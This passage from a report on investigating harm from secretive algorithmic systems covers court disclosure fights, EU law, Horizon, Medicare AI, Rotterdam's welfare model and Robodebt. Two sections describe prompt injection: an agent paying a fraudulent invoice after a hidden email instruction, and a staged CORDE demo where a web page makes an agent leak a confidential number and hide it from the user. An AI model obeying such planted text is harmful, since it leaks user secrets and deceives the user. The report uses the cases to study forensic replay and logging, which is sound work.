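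*Pickett* is an exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to compel disclosure in 21. Some states ask whether experts generally accept a scientific method, while others also ask whether anyone has tested it and how often it errs, but courts mostly refused under both tests. The three courts that ordered disclosure did so in more recent cases, and in all three the defence pointed to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but an investigator facing a similar refusal should look for a related product that independent reviewers have already examined.

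### What *Loomis* allowed

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score calculated by a secret method in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the program weighted his answers and whom it compared him with.

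The court held that he had enough information because he could see his scores, his questionnaire answers and the criminal history that went into the program, and could correct any mistakes. It ordered no further disclosure, but it required future reports to include a warning to judges that the weighting was secret, that the scores rested on group data and that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

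These warnings alerted judges to the problems but gave a defendant no way to find out whether those problems affected him. Loomis could not test, for example, what score he would have received with one fewer arrest or a different employment history. The court relied on a study from New York, where reoffending rates may differ from Wisconsin's.

Whether the COMPAS score was accurate is a separate question from whether it affected the sentence. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. If he was right, the score made no difference, however badly the program worked. The source code can't show whether he was right. Evidence about his reasoning can help, but a judge's later account of his own reasoning is weak evidence.

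### The vendor's case for secrecy

Vendors often have good reasons to object to disclosure. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) gives the example of a streaming service that spends millions of dollars on an algorithm for matching songs to listeners' moods. Patents and copyright probably would not protect the algorithm. If an employee could take it to a rival, the firm might never have paid to develop it.

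Security is another reason for secrecy. Someone who knows that a fraud program flags claims scoring above 70 can adjust a false claim until it scores 69. A vendor may also hold the medical or financial records of thousands of people who have no lawyer in the dispute to protect their privacy.

But the same streaming algorithm might secretly favour songs that earn musicians less. Buccafusco and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a harmful secret from a useful one without examining it. The legal definition of a trade secret does not exclude harmful information, so a damaging secret can qualify, and may be worth more to its owner than a harmless one.

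A company can show a secret to a judge or regulator without losing legal protection. Concern about competitors is therefore a strong reason not to publish the code, but a much weaker reason to stop one expert from reading it under a court order.

A court can sometimes protect people from a secret program without making the vendor disclose it. The Houston school district used such a program to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and some teachers could lose their jobs over the ratings. In 2017 a federal judge reasoned that if the program's secrecy denied teachers a fair process, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. This outcome protected the teachers but did not reveal past errors, so it is more useful to a claimant than to an investigator.

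### Substituting one kind of access for another

A requester who asks only for source code may not get what they need. In the Houston case, the teachers' expert saw much of the code but still could not reproduce the scores, because the program calculated each teacher's score partly from the results of every other teacher's pupils.

Cen and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of access and argue that one can often substitute for another. The substitutes below partly follow their suggestions.

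| Kind of access | What it offers | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A way to try new inputs and compare the results | Documentation, plus the means to build and test a close copy |
| Data | The examples used to build or evaluate the system | A representative sample, or searches that the vendor runs |
| Documentation | Design decisions and known faults | Testing the model and studying its data and logs |
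| Logs | What the system did in actual use | The operator's or user's own copies |
| Expertise | The ability to ask precise questions and interpret the answers | A neutral expert appointed by the court |
| Computing power | Tests on a large scale | Tests that the vendor pays for or runs |
| Infrastructure | The tools needed to run the system | Supervised use of the vendor's tools |

A vendor may prefer to hand over less sensitive material, even if it is expensive to produce. Whether that material is useful depends on the allegation being investigated. A few thousand test queries would probably be more useful than a million lines of code for checking whether a fraud program penalises irregular earnings. But they wouldn't show whether the vendor knew of the problem and ignored it, and investigators would need internal emails for that.

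Some substitutes that vendors offer look equivalent but are not. Workday offered the data used to train part of its software to recognise skills. That data might show what the software learned, but finding out whether it rejected older applicants more often requires records of real applicants and their results.

### Weighing benefit against risk

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges. It is based on existing legal principles, but no court has to follow it.

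1. *Asymmetry.* The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the requester can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the holder has.
2. *Justified access.* The judge identifies the least access that would reproduce the basic elements of the claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the ratio for that minimum.
3. *Alternatives.* The holder can propose other records or safeguards, provided they are functionally equivalent for the requester's purpose and do not lower the ratio.

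*Benefit* here means what the requester would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. *Risk* means the holder's possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a claimant alleges that a vendor's fraud program scores people with irregular earnings too high. She has only her own score and a few neighbours' scores, while the vendor and the welfare agency have everything else, so she passes the first part. The minimum access for her claim might be a set of test queries, the agency's threshold and a sample of past claims without names. The figures below are invented.

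| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum | $200,000 | 1% of $2 million = $20,000 | 10 |
| The minimum and the vendor's internal test reports | $260,000 | 1% of $2.5 million = $25,000 | 10.4 |
| The minimum, the source code and all training data | $600,000 | 3% of $10 million = $300,000 | 2 |

The request for test reports passes, and the request for the code and training data fails. The vendor could then offer to run test cases of the claimant's choosing instead of handing over its reports. The judge should accept this offer only if those tests would reveal as much about irregular earnings as the reports would.

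The outcome depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If a protective order cut the chance of a leak in the last row from 3% to 0.5%, the risk would fall to $50,000 and the ratio would rise to 12, so the request would pass. The 3% would be a guess, since there is no good record of how often experts leak source code. The $10 million would come from the vendor, which has a strong incentive to overstate it.

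Benefit is hardly easier to measure. The cost of recreating a record is a poor guide to its value as evidence. Training data may cost millions to assemble and prove nothing, while a one-line email admitting a fault might decide the case and be impossible to recreate. Cen and colleagues chose this measure partly because nobody can know before trial how likely a record is to prove the claim. That is a fair reason, but the ratio therefore leaves out that likelihood, which is what the judge most needs to know.

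Using a ratio can also block a disclosure that would do more good than harm. In the last row, the code and training data add $400,000 of benefit for $280,000 of extra risk. The request fails only because the minimum access was so safe. If the minimum access had been riskier, with a ratio of 2, the same request would have passed.

When weighing the risk of disclosure, a judge would also have to disregard the vendor's fear of losing the lawsuit. Otherwise, the more damaging a record was, the stronger the case for hiding it would be. The test is probably most useful as an ordered list of questions, without the arithmetic. It requires the requester to state a purpose, and requires a vendor that refuses one record to offer another that would serve that purpose.

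### European rules on secrecy

European law gives a person affected by an automated decision a right to an explanation, whether or not they sue. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because a credit firm's automated check found her credit too weak. The firm said its method was a trade secret.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The firm could, for example, tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If it believed that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interest in access against the firm's interest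 in secrecy case by case. National law could not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The explanation is a counterfactual about the score, such as "with no missed payments, you would have passed". It does not show what an official would have done with a different score. The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, although the court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An operator that says a human made the decision may therefore dispute both that the right applies and that the score caused the outcome.

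Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can demand the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to assess compliance and if testing and documents have proved insufficient. Article 78 requires them to request only what is strictly necessary and to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code, except where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, for instance to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. A regulator may therefore learn what caused a harm but be unable to show the victim the evidence.

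Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, especially because of technical complexity, but shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules partly break the circle, because a plausible claim is enough to obtain evidence and refusing to disclose it can hurt the defendant's case.

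The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. A car sold in 2025 stays under the old rules, although a substantial software change after 9 December 2026 may bring it under the new ones. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself, so a wrongful debt like those under Robodebt would not qualify.

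### Fujitsu's error log

The Post Office litigation in England depended on a record that the Post Office at first said it did not control. Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, the accounting system in British post office branches, which used no machine learning. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters. Computer Weekly reports that Alan Bates and 554 others brought a group action against the Post Office.

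The claimants said that Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, in which its support staff described faults and how to deal with them. Fujitsu was not a party to the case, but its contract gave the Post Office rights over records relating to Fujitsu's performance of the service. The Post Office argued that the log was not such a record and was therefore outside its control. It later dropped that argument, got Fujitsu to download the log in a usable form, and agreed to a court order for its disclosure. An investigator can likewise name the record and check whether the operator's contract lets the operator demand it from the vendor.

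Experts for both sides could then match entries in the log with Fujitsu's records of individual incidents. They agreed they had seen strong evidence of 12 to 29 separate bugs that caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults and the years in which branches experienced them. The judge found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that there was a material risk of the system itself causing shortfalls. Disclosure was still difficult, and the Post Office Scandal Project's *Conduct of the Bates Litigation* (2021), an academic study of the lawyers' work, has a section on problems attributable to Fujitsu.

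A list of bugs does not show that one of them caused a particular shortfall. A Post Office board paper from around the end of the litigation noted that each past conviction would need a complete review, including any effect a bug had on the facts of the case. It also noted that the Post Office might have to tell convicted subpostmasters about the bugs and about its and Fujitsu's ability to access branch accounts remotely.

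In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because Horizon's figures had been essential to those prosecutions and the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose the system's problems, which made the trials unfair. The court did not need proof that a bug had caused each shortfall, so the log was more useful to the convicted subpostmasters than it could have been to an investigator trying to explain a single shortfall.

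### What freedom-of-information suits yield

People who are not suing a vendor can request the government's records about it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, requested records on WISeR, a trial programme in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people. Under WISeR, private companies have used AI since January 2026 to review requests for certain treatments in six states before Medicare agrees to pay. A clinician must review every denial. The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings.

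EFF's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), sent on 29 January, sought records including any tests for accuracy, bias and invented output. The law usually gives an agency 20 business days to respond. Healthcare Dive reported that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the scheme, acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF sued in March. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, more than seven months after its request. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*.

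The records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer that should have taken three. Poor quality scores cut a company's payment rate by only 5 to 10%. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

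Some of these records are evidence of what caused the delays and denials. About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. If it did, its AI could not have wrongly denied a request in that period. Its online portal was also more than a month late. Doctors in Ohio complained of patients waiting in pain, and software that did not work yet is a likelier explanation for early delays there than a faulty prediction. In Washington state, Virtix's high denial rate could reflect its AI, its reviewers, its financial incentives or the requests themselves, and totals are not enough to distinguish these causes.

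The AI systems remain largely unexplained. EFF lists contracts, payment rules, status reports, doctors' complaints and applications from 66 companies among the records released, but no tests of the AI for accuracy or bias. An application may describe the software, but the company wrote it to win a contract. The tests may be among records still to come, or CMS may be withholding them, since US law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. CMS may also never have had any tests to release.

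Investigators have reason to find out which explanation is right. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a program that had cut their care budgets and asked for its accuracy and bias tests, but the state had never carried out any. If no one has run such tests on WISeR either, their absence would be evidence of how CMS supervised its vendors. If the vendors have tests that CMS never requested, the released agreements may show whether CMS has the right to demand them.

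## Inspecting a system without making its secrets public

After a court or a vendor allows an investigator to examine a system, the two sides still have to agree on where the examination will take place, which tools the investigator may use, and who may read the results. The usual arrangements differ in what the investigator can learn and what could leak.

| Arrangement | What an investigator can learn | What could leak |
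|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Whatever the files contain, using the investigator's own tools | Everything handed over, if someone breaks the order |
| Review room | How the code works, or what the training data contains | Whatever reviewers remember, note down or print |
| Neutral court expert | Answers to the questions the court sets | The contents of the expert's report |
| Queries to a frozen model | How the output changes with the input | Enough answers to imitate the model, if nobody limits the queries |
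| Supervised replay | Whether the harmful output recurs, and which inputs matter | Data from the incident, including other people's |

Under a protective order, the files leave the vendor's control but are protected by the threat of court sanctions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025) reproduces an order with three tiers: confidential, lawyers' eyes only, and source code. The order also covers extracts and summaries, so an investigator who hopes to publish should negotiate at the start which conclusions will be unrestricted. A protective order can also weaken an objection to disclosure. In November 2025 a judge told OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the company had not explained why its users' privacy would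 be at risk despite the protective order.

Vendors often insist that their most valuable material be inspected in a review room. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) notes that a court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a room with no internet connection. According to Futurism, authors suing OpenAI could view training data at its San Francisco headquarters, on a locked-down computer and without their own electronics. Sterne Kessler's *Corporate Counsel Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation 2025* (2025) explains that reviewers can typically take notes and request printouts but may not copy the data directly. These rules suit reading better than testing, because reviewers can't freely bring in their own software.

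A neutral expert can see both sides' secrets and report only conclusions. This arrangement reveals the least, but nobody else can check the reasoning, and the expert may never examine a fault that the court did not ask about. Query access lets investigators test their own theories without seeing the code, but a vendor that hosts the frozen model can usually log the queries and work out what the investigators suspect.

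### The *New York Times* virtual machines

In *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, newspapers wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used to train its models. The training data filled several hundred terabytes, so OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) where the newspapers' lawyers and experts could search it. Cen and colleagues argue that this shifted the work and the risk of error to the newspapers, although OpenAI knew the data far better.

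The two sides described the first weeks of the search in a joint letter to the court dated 1 November 2024 (available from Law360). The newspapers had spent 27 person-days on the search and counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They complained that OpenAI had delayed or refused to install software and had shut down searches in progress. OpenAI blamed the newspapers' consultants for overloading the file system with malformed searches, and said the disruptions stopped once the consultants followed its guidance.

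By then the newspapers had found millions of their works in the data, and they wanted OpenAI to identify the rest. OpenAI objected that this amounted to almost 500 million separate requests about nearly 20 million works. Cen and colleagues place these requests after the deletion described next, but the letter shows that the newspapers made them before it.

*OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* reports that, according to the newspapers' lawyers, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' search data on one machine on 14 November. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had gone. They had to redo a week's work. They had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied deleting any evidence. It said that a configuration change the newspapers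 had requested removed the folder structure from a drive meant only for temporary storage.

In all the accounts, the loss followed something OpenAI did on a machine it ran. The machine's administrative logs might show whether the newspapers' request caused the loss, but OpenAI presumably holds those logs too. An inspection agreement can reduce this risk by requiring a daily backup that the vendor cannot alter, written notice before any change to the machine, and a record of administrators' actions.

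Cen and colleagues report that OpenAI later took on more of the work, and would search its training data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This spares the newspapers much of the labour, but the search can miss paraphrases and very short excerpts, and the newspapers depend on OpenAI to run it properly.

### Replaying the incident

In a replay, the investigator runs the system again on the inputs from the incident. For example, if a company's AI agent paid a fraudulent invoice after reading an email that contained a hidden instruction, the investigator would run the agent again on the same inputs, including that email.

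1. *Restore the version and inputs.* The investigator loads that day's model, standing instructions, settings and tools, checks them against any hashes from the time, and supplies the same email and user request.
2. *Run it repeatedly.* In 200 runs, the agent pays the invoice 60 times, or 30%.
3. *Change one input.* The investigator deletes the hidden instruction and leaves everything else alone. In another 200 runs, the agent pays twice, or 1%.
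4. *Compare.* The formula for the probability of necessity gives (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.30, or about 97%.

This is much better evidence than a comparison of flagged and unflagged benefit claims, because the two sets of runs differ only in the deleted instruction. The investigator can then restore the instruction and make a different change, such as switching on a filter the vendor recommended. If payments again almost disappear, the missing filter was also a but-for cause. The percentages for different causes don't have to add up to 100.

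One run is enough to test simple arithmetic like Robodebt's, but not a language model. Even with the model's random word choice switched off, results can vary with the server's software and how it groups requests. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that a single changed choice alters every later word. Failure to reproduce the harm is therefore weak evidence that the system was not responsible. If the agent never makes the wrongful payment in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean many wrongful payments across thousands of invoices.

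Replay works less well if the agent relied on live data. The investigator can feed the agent the search results and database replies in the original logs, but only while it makes the same requests. Once it searches for something new, the logs contain no result to return. If the operator has since corrected the database and kept no copy of the old version, the replay shows how the system behaves in a similar situation, which may not be the one that led to the harm.

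Human decisions are even harder to recreate. A replay can rebuild the screen a caseworker saw, but the caseworker now knows how the case ended. Showing the screen to new reviewers would help establish how people tend to respond to it, but it would not settle what this caseworker would have done.

### Proving which model ran

An investigator may also doubt that the model in the review room is the one that produced the harmful output. A hash that the vendor deposited early on (a *hash commitment*) shows whether the model files have changed since, but not whether the vendor's servers were running that model when they produced the output.

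*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) extends the idea to the computation. The vendor commits to all the intermediate values in a run, and the checker asks to see a few of them. In a test, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. However, the spot check exposes the weights it examines and could miss a small change elsewhere.

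A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input, without disclosing the model's weights. Roughly, the vendor's computer writes the calculation as a long list of equations and combines them using random numbers that the vendor cannot choose. If any step was wrong, the combined equations would almost certainly fail, so the checker does not have to repeat the whole calculation.

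Full proofs have become considerably cheaper. Solberg's system, Sable, needs 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request (a token is a word or part of one) to a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and has proved outputs from a model with about 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks only one token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time per processor at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the input.

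For an investigator, the bigger problem is that both systems produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that varies between runs. On a standard test text, Sable's version and the original gave the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore poor evidence of what the original output to a user last March. It would be good evidence if the vendor had been serving the whole-number version all along.

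Song proposes to keep the ordinary model and prove random samples of its work. The default settings are designed to catch a vendor that swaps in a cheaper model, but a vendor could replace just under half the tokens in a reply and still pass. That may be acceptable to customers checking that they get what they paid for, but it may be too loose for an investigation, where the harm may depend on one digit in a dose.

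Other methods, such as *DiFR* (2025), rerun a reply with the same random seed and tolerate small numerical differences. Song notes that these checks need the weights, the full text and the seed. An ordinary customer of a closed model has none of these, but an investigator supervising a replay might obtain all three.

### Trusted hardware and CORDE

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The hardware signs a hash of the software that started in that area, so an outsider can check which program is running before sending any data. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But as Song observes, the outsider has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

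*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) presents CORDE, a system built on such hardware that keeps a user's data inside the protected environment unless it first records the disclosure. An AI agent runs in one environment and a log runs in another. Before the agent sends anything derived from a user's data to an outside service, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason, and waits for the log to confirm the entry. Each user's entries are numbered consecutively, so users who retrieve their entries can see whether any are missing.

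Shiina and colleagues demonstrated an investigation with made-up data. A user gave an AI agent a confidential reference number, told it not to share the number, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address and not to mention doing so. The agent sent the number and told the user only the opening hours. The user found the disclosure in the log and sent the provider a summary that left out the number.

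The provider then started a second AI agent inside the protected environment to investigate. This agent read the saved conversation and wrote a short report, which CORDE declared before the provider could read it. The agent correctly reported that the instruction came from the web page and that sending the number was unauthorised, so the provider got a diagnosis without seeing the secret.

That is a promising way around a privacy objection, but the evidence for it is a single staged incident. The investigator program removed the number because it was instructed to omit unnecessary private details, and no technical barrier would have stopped it from including the number. It also inferred the cause from the order of the messages. Rerunning the conversation without the malicious instruction would have tested that inference.

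CORDE raised the average time over 723 test tasks by only 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. When random word choice was switched off and a setting stopped simultaneous requests from affecting each other, the agent made the same tool calls and gave the same final answers in every task, with or without CORDE. A vendor that ran its service with these settings would make incidents much easier to reproduce.

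CORDE depends on several assumptions:

- The hardware works as its makers promise, and nobody uses a side-channel attack.
- Somebody trustworthy has reviewed the code, including the large parts that CORDE's automatic checker does not examine.
- The provider avoids tricks that would leave a suspicious record, such as declaring encrypted text that only it can read.
- The log stays available. If too many of its servers fail, users get an error and may lose access to the old entries.

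The assumption about the provider's conduct is reasonable for a company protecting its reputation, but less reasonable for one facing a large damages claim, which might rather lose a log than hand over incriminating evidence. The provider also starts the investigation and writes the instructions for the investigator program. An outside investigator would need the right to do both.

These cryptographic and hardware methods can prove what ran or what the system recorded, but not whether the system caused harm. Proof that a program gave a family a fraud score of 71 would not show whether the caseworker would have stopped the payment without the score.

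### What full access revealed in Rotterdam

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained unusually complete access to a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which is separate from the tax authority's model in the childcare benefits scandal. Rotterdam's model used machine learning to combine 315 facts about each person into a risk score, and those in the top 10% could face an investigation.

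After nearly two years of requests and negotiation, the city released the code and the model file but withheld the training data on privacy grounds. Instead, it sent charts summarising each variable, in a file that also contained real records, without names, which the city had included by accident. Lighthouse Reports used these records for its tests, although the city asked it to delete them. Anyone who releases a summary to protect the underlying data should check that the file doesn't also contain the records themselves.

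The journalists changed one input at a time, as in a replay. They made two copies of the records, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and ran both through the model. It flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. When they set everyone's Dutch to poor in one copy and good in the other, it flagged people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as often.

This method separated the effect of a trait from the effects of other traits that accompany it. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the records overall. When the journalists changed every record to show a parent of one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts about parents, such as their relationship history.

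Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) follows a typical 30-year-old man, ranked 16,815th on a list of about 30,000 people, where those ranked above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing him to a woman raised the rank by 4,542 places, adding two children raised it by 2,134, and ending a long relationship raised it by 3,267, to 26,758. Adding trouble paying bills raised it another 1,959 places, above the cut-off. The size of each increase depends on the order of the changes, because how the model uses one fact depends on the others.

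Some faults were visible only in the code and data. The model converted caseworkers' written comments to 1 and blank fields to 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Being young raised the score more than any other trait, but the training records included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had found similar bias.

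The journalists still could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about women, or about people who spoke Dutch poorly, than about others. The city would not say which people in the training data had broken the rules, so nobody outside could compare the scores with the results of past investigations. Rotterdam also retrained the model every year, and the journalists had only the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70% of its variables had also been in the 2017–2018 version, which is too little overlap to infer how that earlier version scored anyone.

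Access to the model could not show whether it caused a particular person's investigation, either. Until 2021 Rotterdam also selected people at random and by theme, such as all the men in one postcode. A mother with a high score might have received a visit because of a random draw, and an official might have cut her benefits over a real but innocent mistake on a form. To establish the model's role in her case, an investigator would need the city's record of why it selected her and the file showing what officials did next.

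## Getting past cabinet and legal confidentiality: Robodebt

In Rotterdam, journalists could run the model but could not see the files that would show how it had affected a particular person. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, anyone who still had their old payslips could show that a debt was wrong, but outsiders could not see the legal advice and cabinet papers in which officials had discussed whether the method was lawful.

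Robodebt used rule-based automation, so there was no trained model to inspect. The most important secrecy claims came from the government, which designed and ran the scheme and held most of the evidence about it.

### How the scheme produced false debts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Under that law, a person's benefit depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight.

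Human Services had for years compared the income that recipients reported with the annual figures that employers gave the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details of each payment. The royal commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains what changed in 2015 and 2016:

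1. The software compared the employer's annual figure with the income the recipient had reported.
2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights of the employment period. Employers often gave that period as the whole year.
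4. If the average was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the department demanded the difference, often with a 10% penalty.

Mia is an invented recipient, and the benefit rules here are simplified. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight (all amounts in this section are in Australian dollars). A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above that. Mia has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Over the year she earns $26,000.

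| For each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $450 × 13 = $5,850 |

With the penalty, the department would demand $6,435 from Mia, who owed nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so the understatement doesn't reduce the false debt.

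The but-for question is unusually easy here. Mia's debt disappears when her real fortnightly income is put into the same formula, so averaging caused the whole debt. To show this, Mia would have to produce payslips from perhaps five years earlier, but the department's website had told recipients to keep them for only six months. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the department left its compliance team's phone number off the first letter so that people would respond online.

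The government defended averaging by saying it happened only when people failed to cooperate. But in the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could expect to use averages for most of the others. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people in the online scheme, or 76%, had debts based on averaging.

### How the legal problem stayed hidden

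Social Services lawyers raised the problem before the scheme began. The New Daily's *Legal arguments delay robodebt evidence* (2022) quotes their December 2014 advice that the proposal "may not be consistent with the legislative framework". On 12 February 2015, officials sent ministers a briefing called the Executive Minute, noting that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary legislation.

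By 3 March, officials had drafted a budget proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

The next chance to expose the problem came in early 2017, after newspapers had reported many wrong debts, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services did not send him the 2014 advice. It sent a new opinion by one of its own lawyers, who thought the government could use averages "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) describes the royal commission evidence about this.

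When the Ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the advice but wrote that Human Services had since removed the legal concern by changing the process to let recipients correct the figures. The plan had always included that step. The officials also withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the advice concerned the same scheme.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers cited this conclusion for more than two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

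Missing evidence only partly explains the Ombudsman's mistake. Before he reported, he had two contradictory legal opinions and a weak explanation for the difference, and he decided not to raise the question. Human Services staff also contributed heavily to his report. An investigator in that position could ask for the instructions the lawyers were given for each opinion, then get an independent opinion.

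One of Human Services' own lawyers, Mark Gladman, told a colleague in January 2017 that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to consult the government's solicitors, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

In 2018 Social Services finally sought advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. In August the firm gave draft advice that the government could not lawfully determine a person's benefit by averaging. The department never had the draft finalised and never acted on it. At the royal commission, Anne Pulford, a departmental lawyer, agreed that the department simply left unfavourable advice in draft. InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear, just forget* (2022) discusses her evidence. A request for "final legal advice" would have missed this document, so investigators should also ask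 for drafts, instructions to lawyers and law firms' invoices.

Something similar happened to a critical report prepared by PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the consultants Human Services hired in 2017 to help fix the scheme's operation. The department paid the rest of the fee but never took delivery. An undelivered report may still be on the consultant's computers, where a demand addressed only to the department may not reach it.

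Litigation could have produced a public ruling much earlier. Recipients could challenge their debts at a tribunal, and some tribunal members ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed the rulings in those cases but otherwise ignored them. The departments' own arrangements required it to refer the rulings to Social Services to consider an appeal, but it did not. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers had little chance of learning about them.

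In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt of about $4,000 in the Federal Court. InDaily Queensland's *Morrison’s robodebt inquiry bid to release secret Cabinet documents* (2022) reports that government solicitors advised Human Services it had a "very good" chance of losing. The department recalculated the debt from her actual income, found she owed nothing and avoided a ruling. A former manager, Craig Storen, told the commission he had believed the advice applied only to her case, although the solicitors had interpreted a law that covered every recipient.

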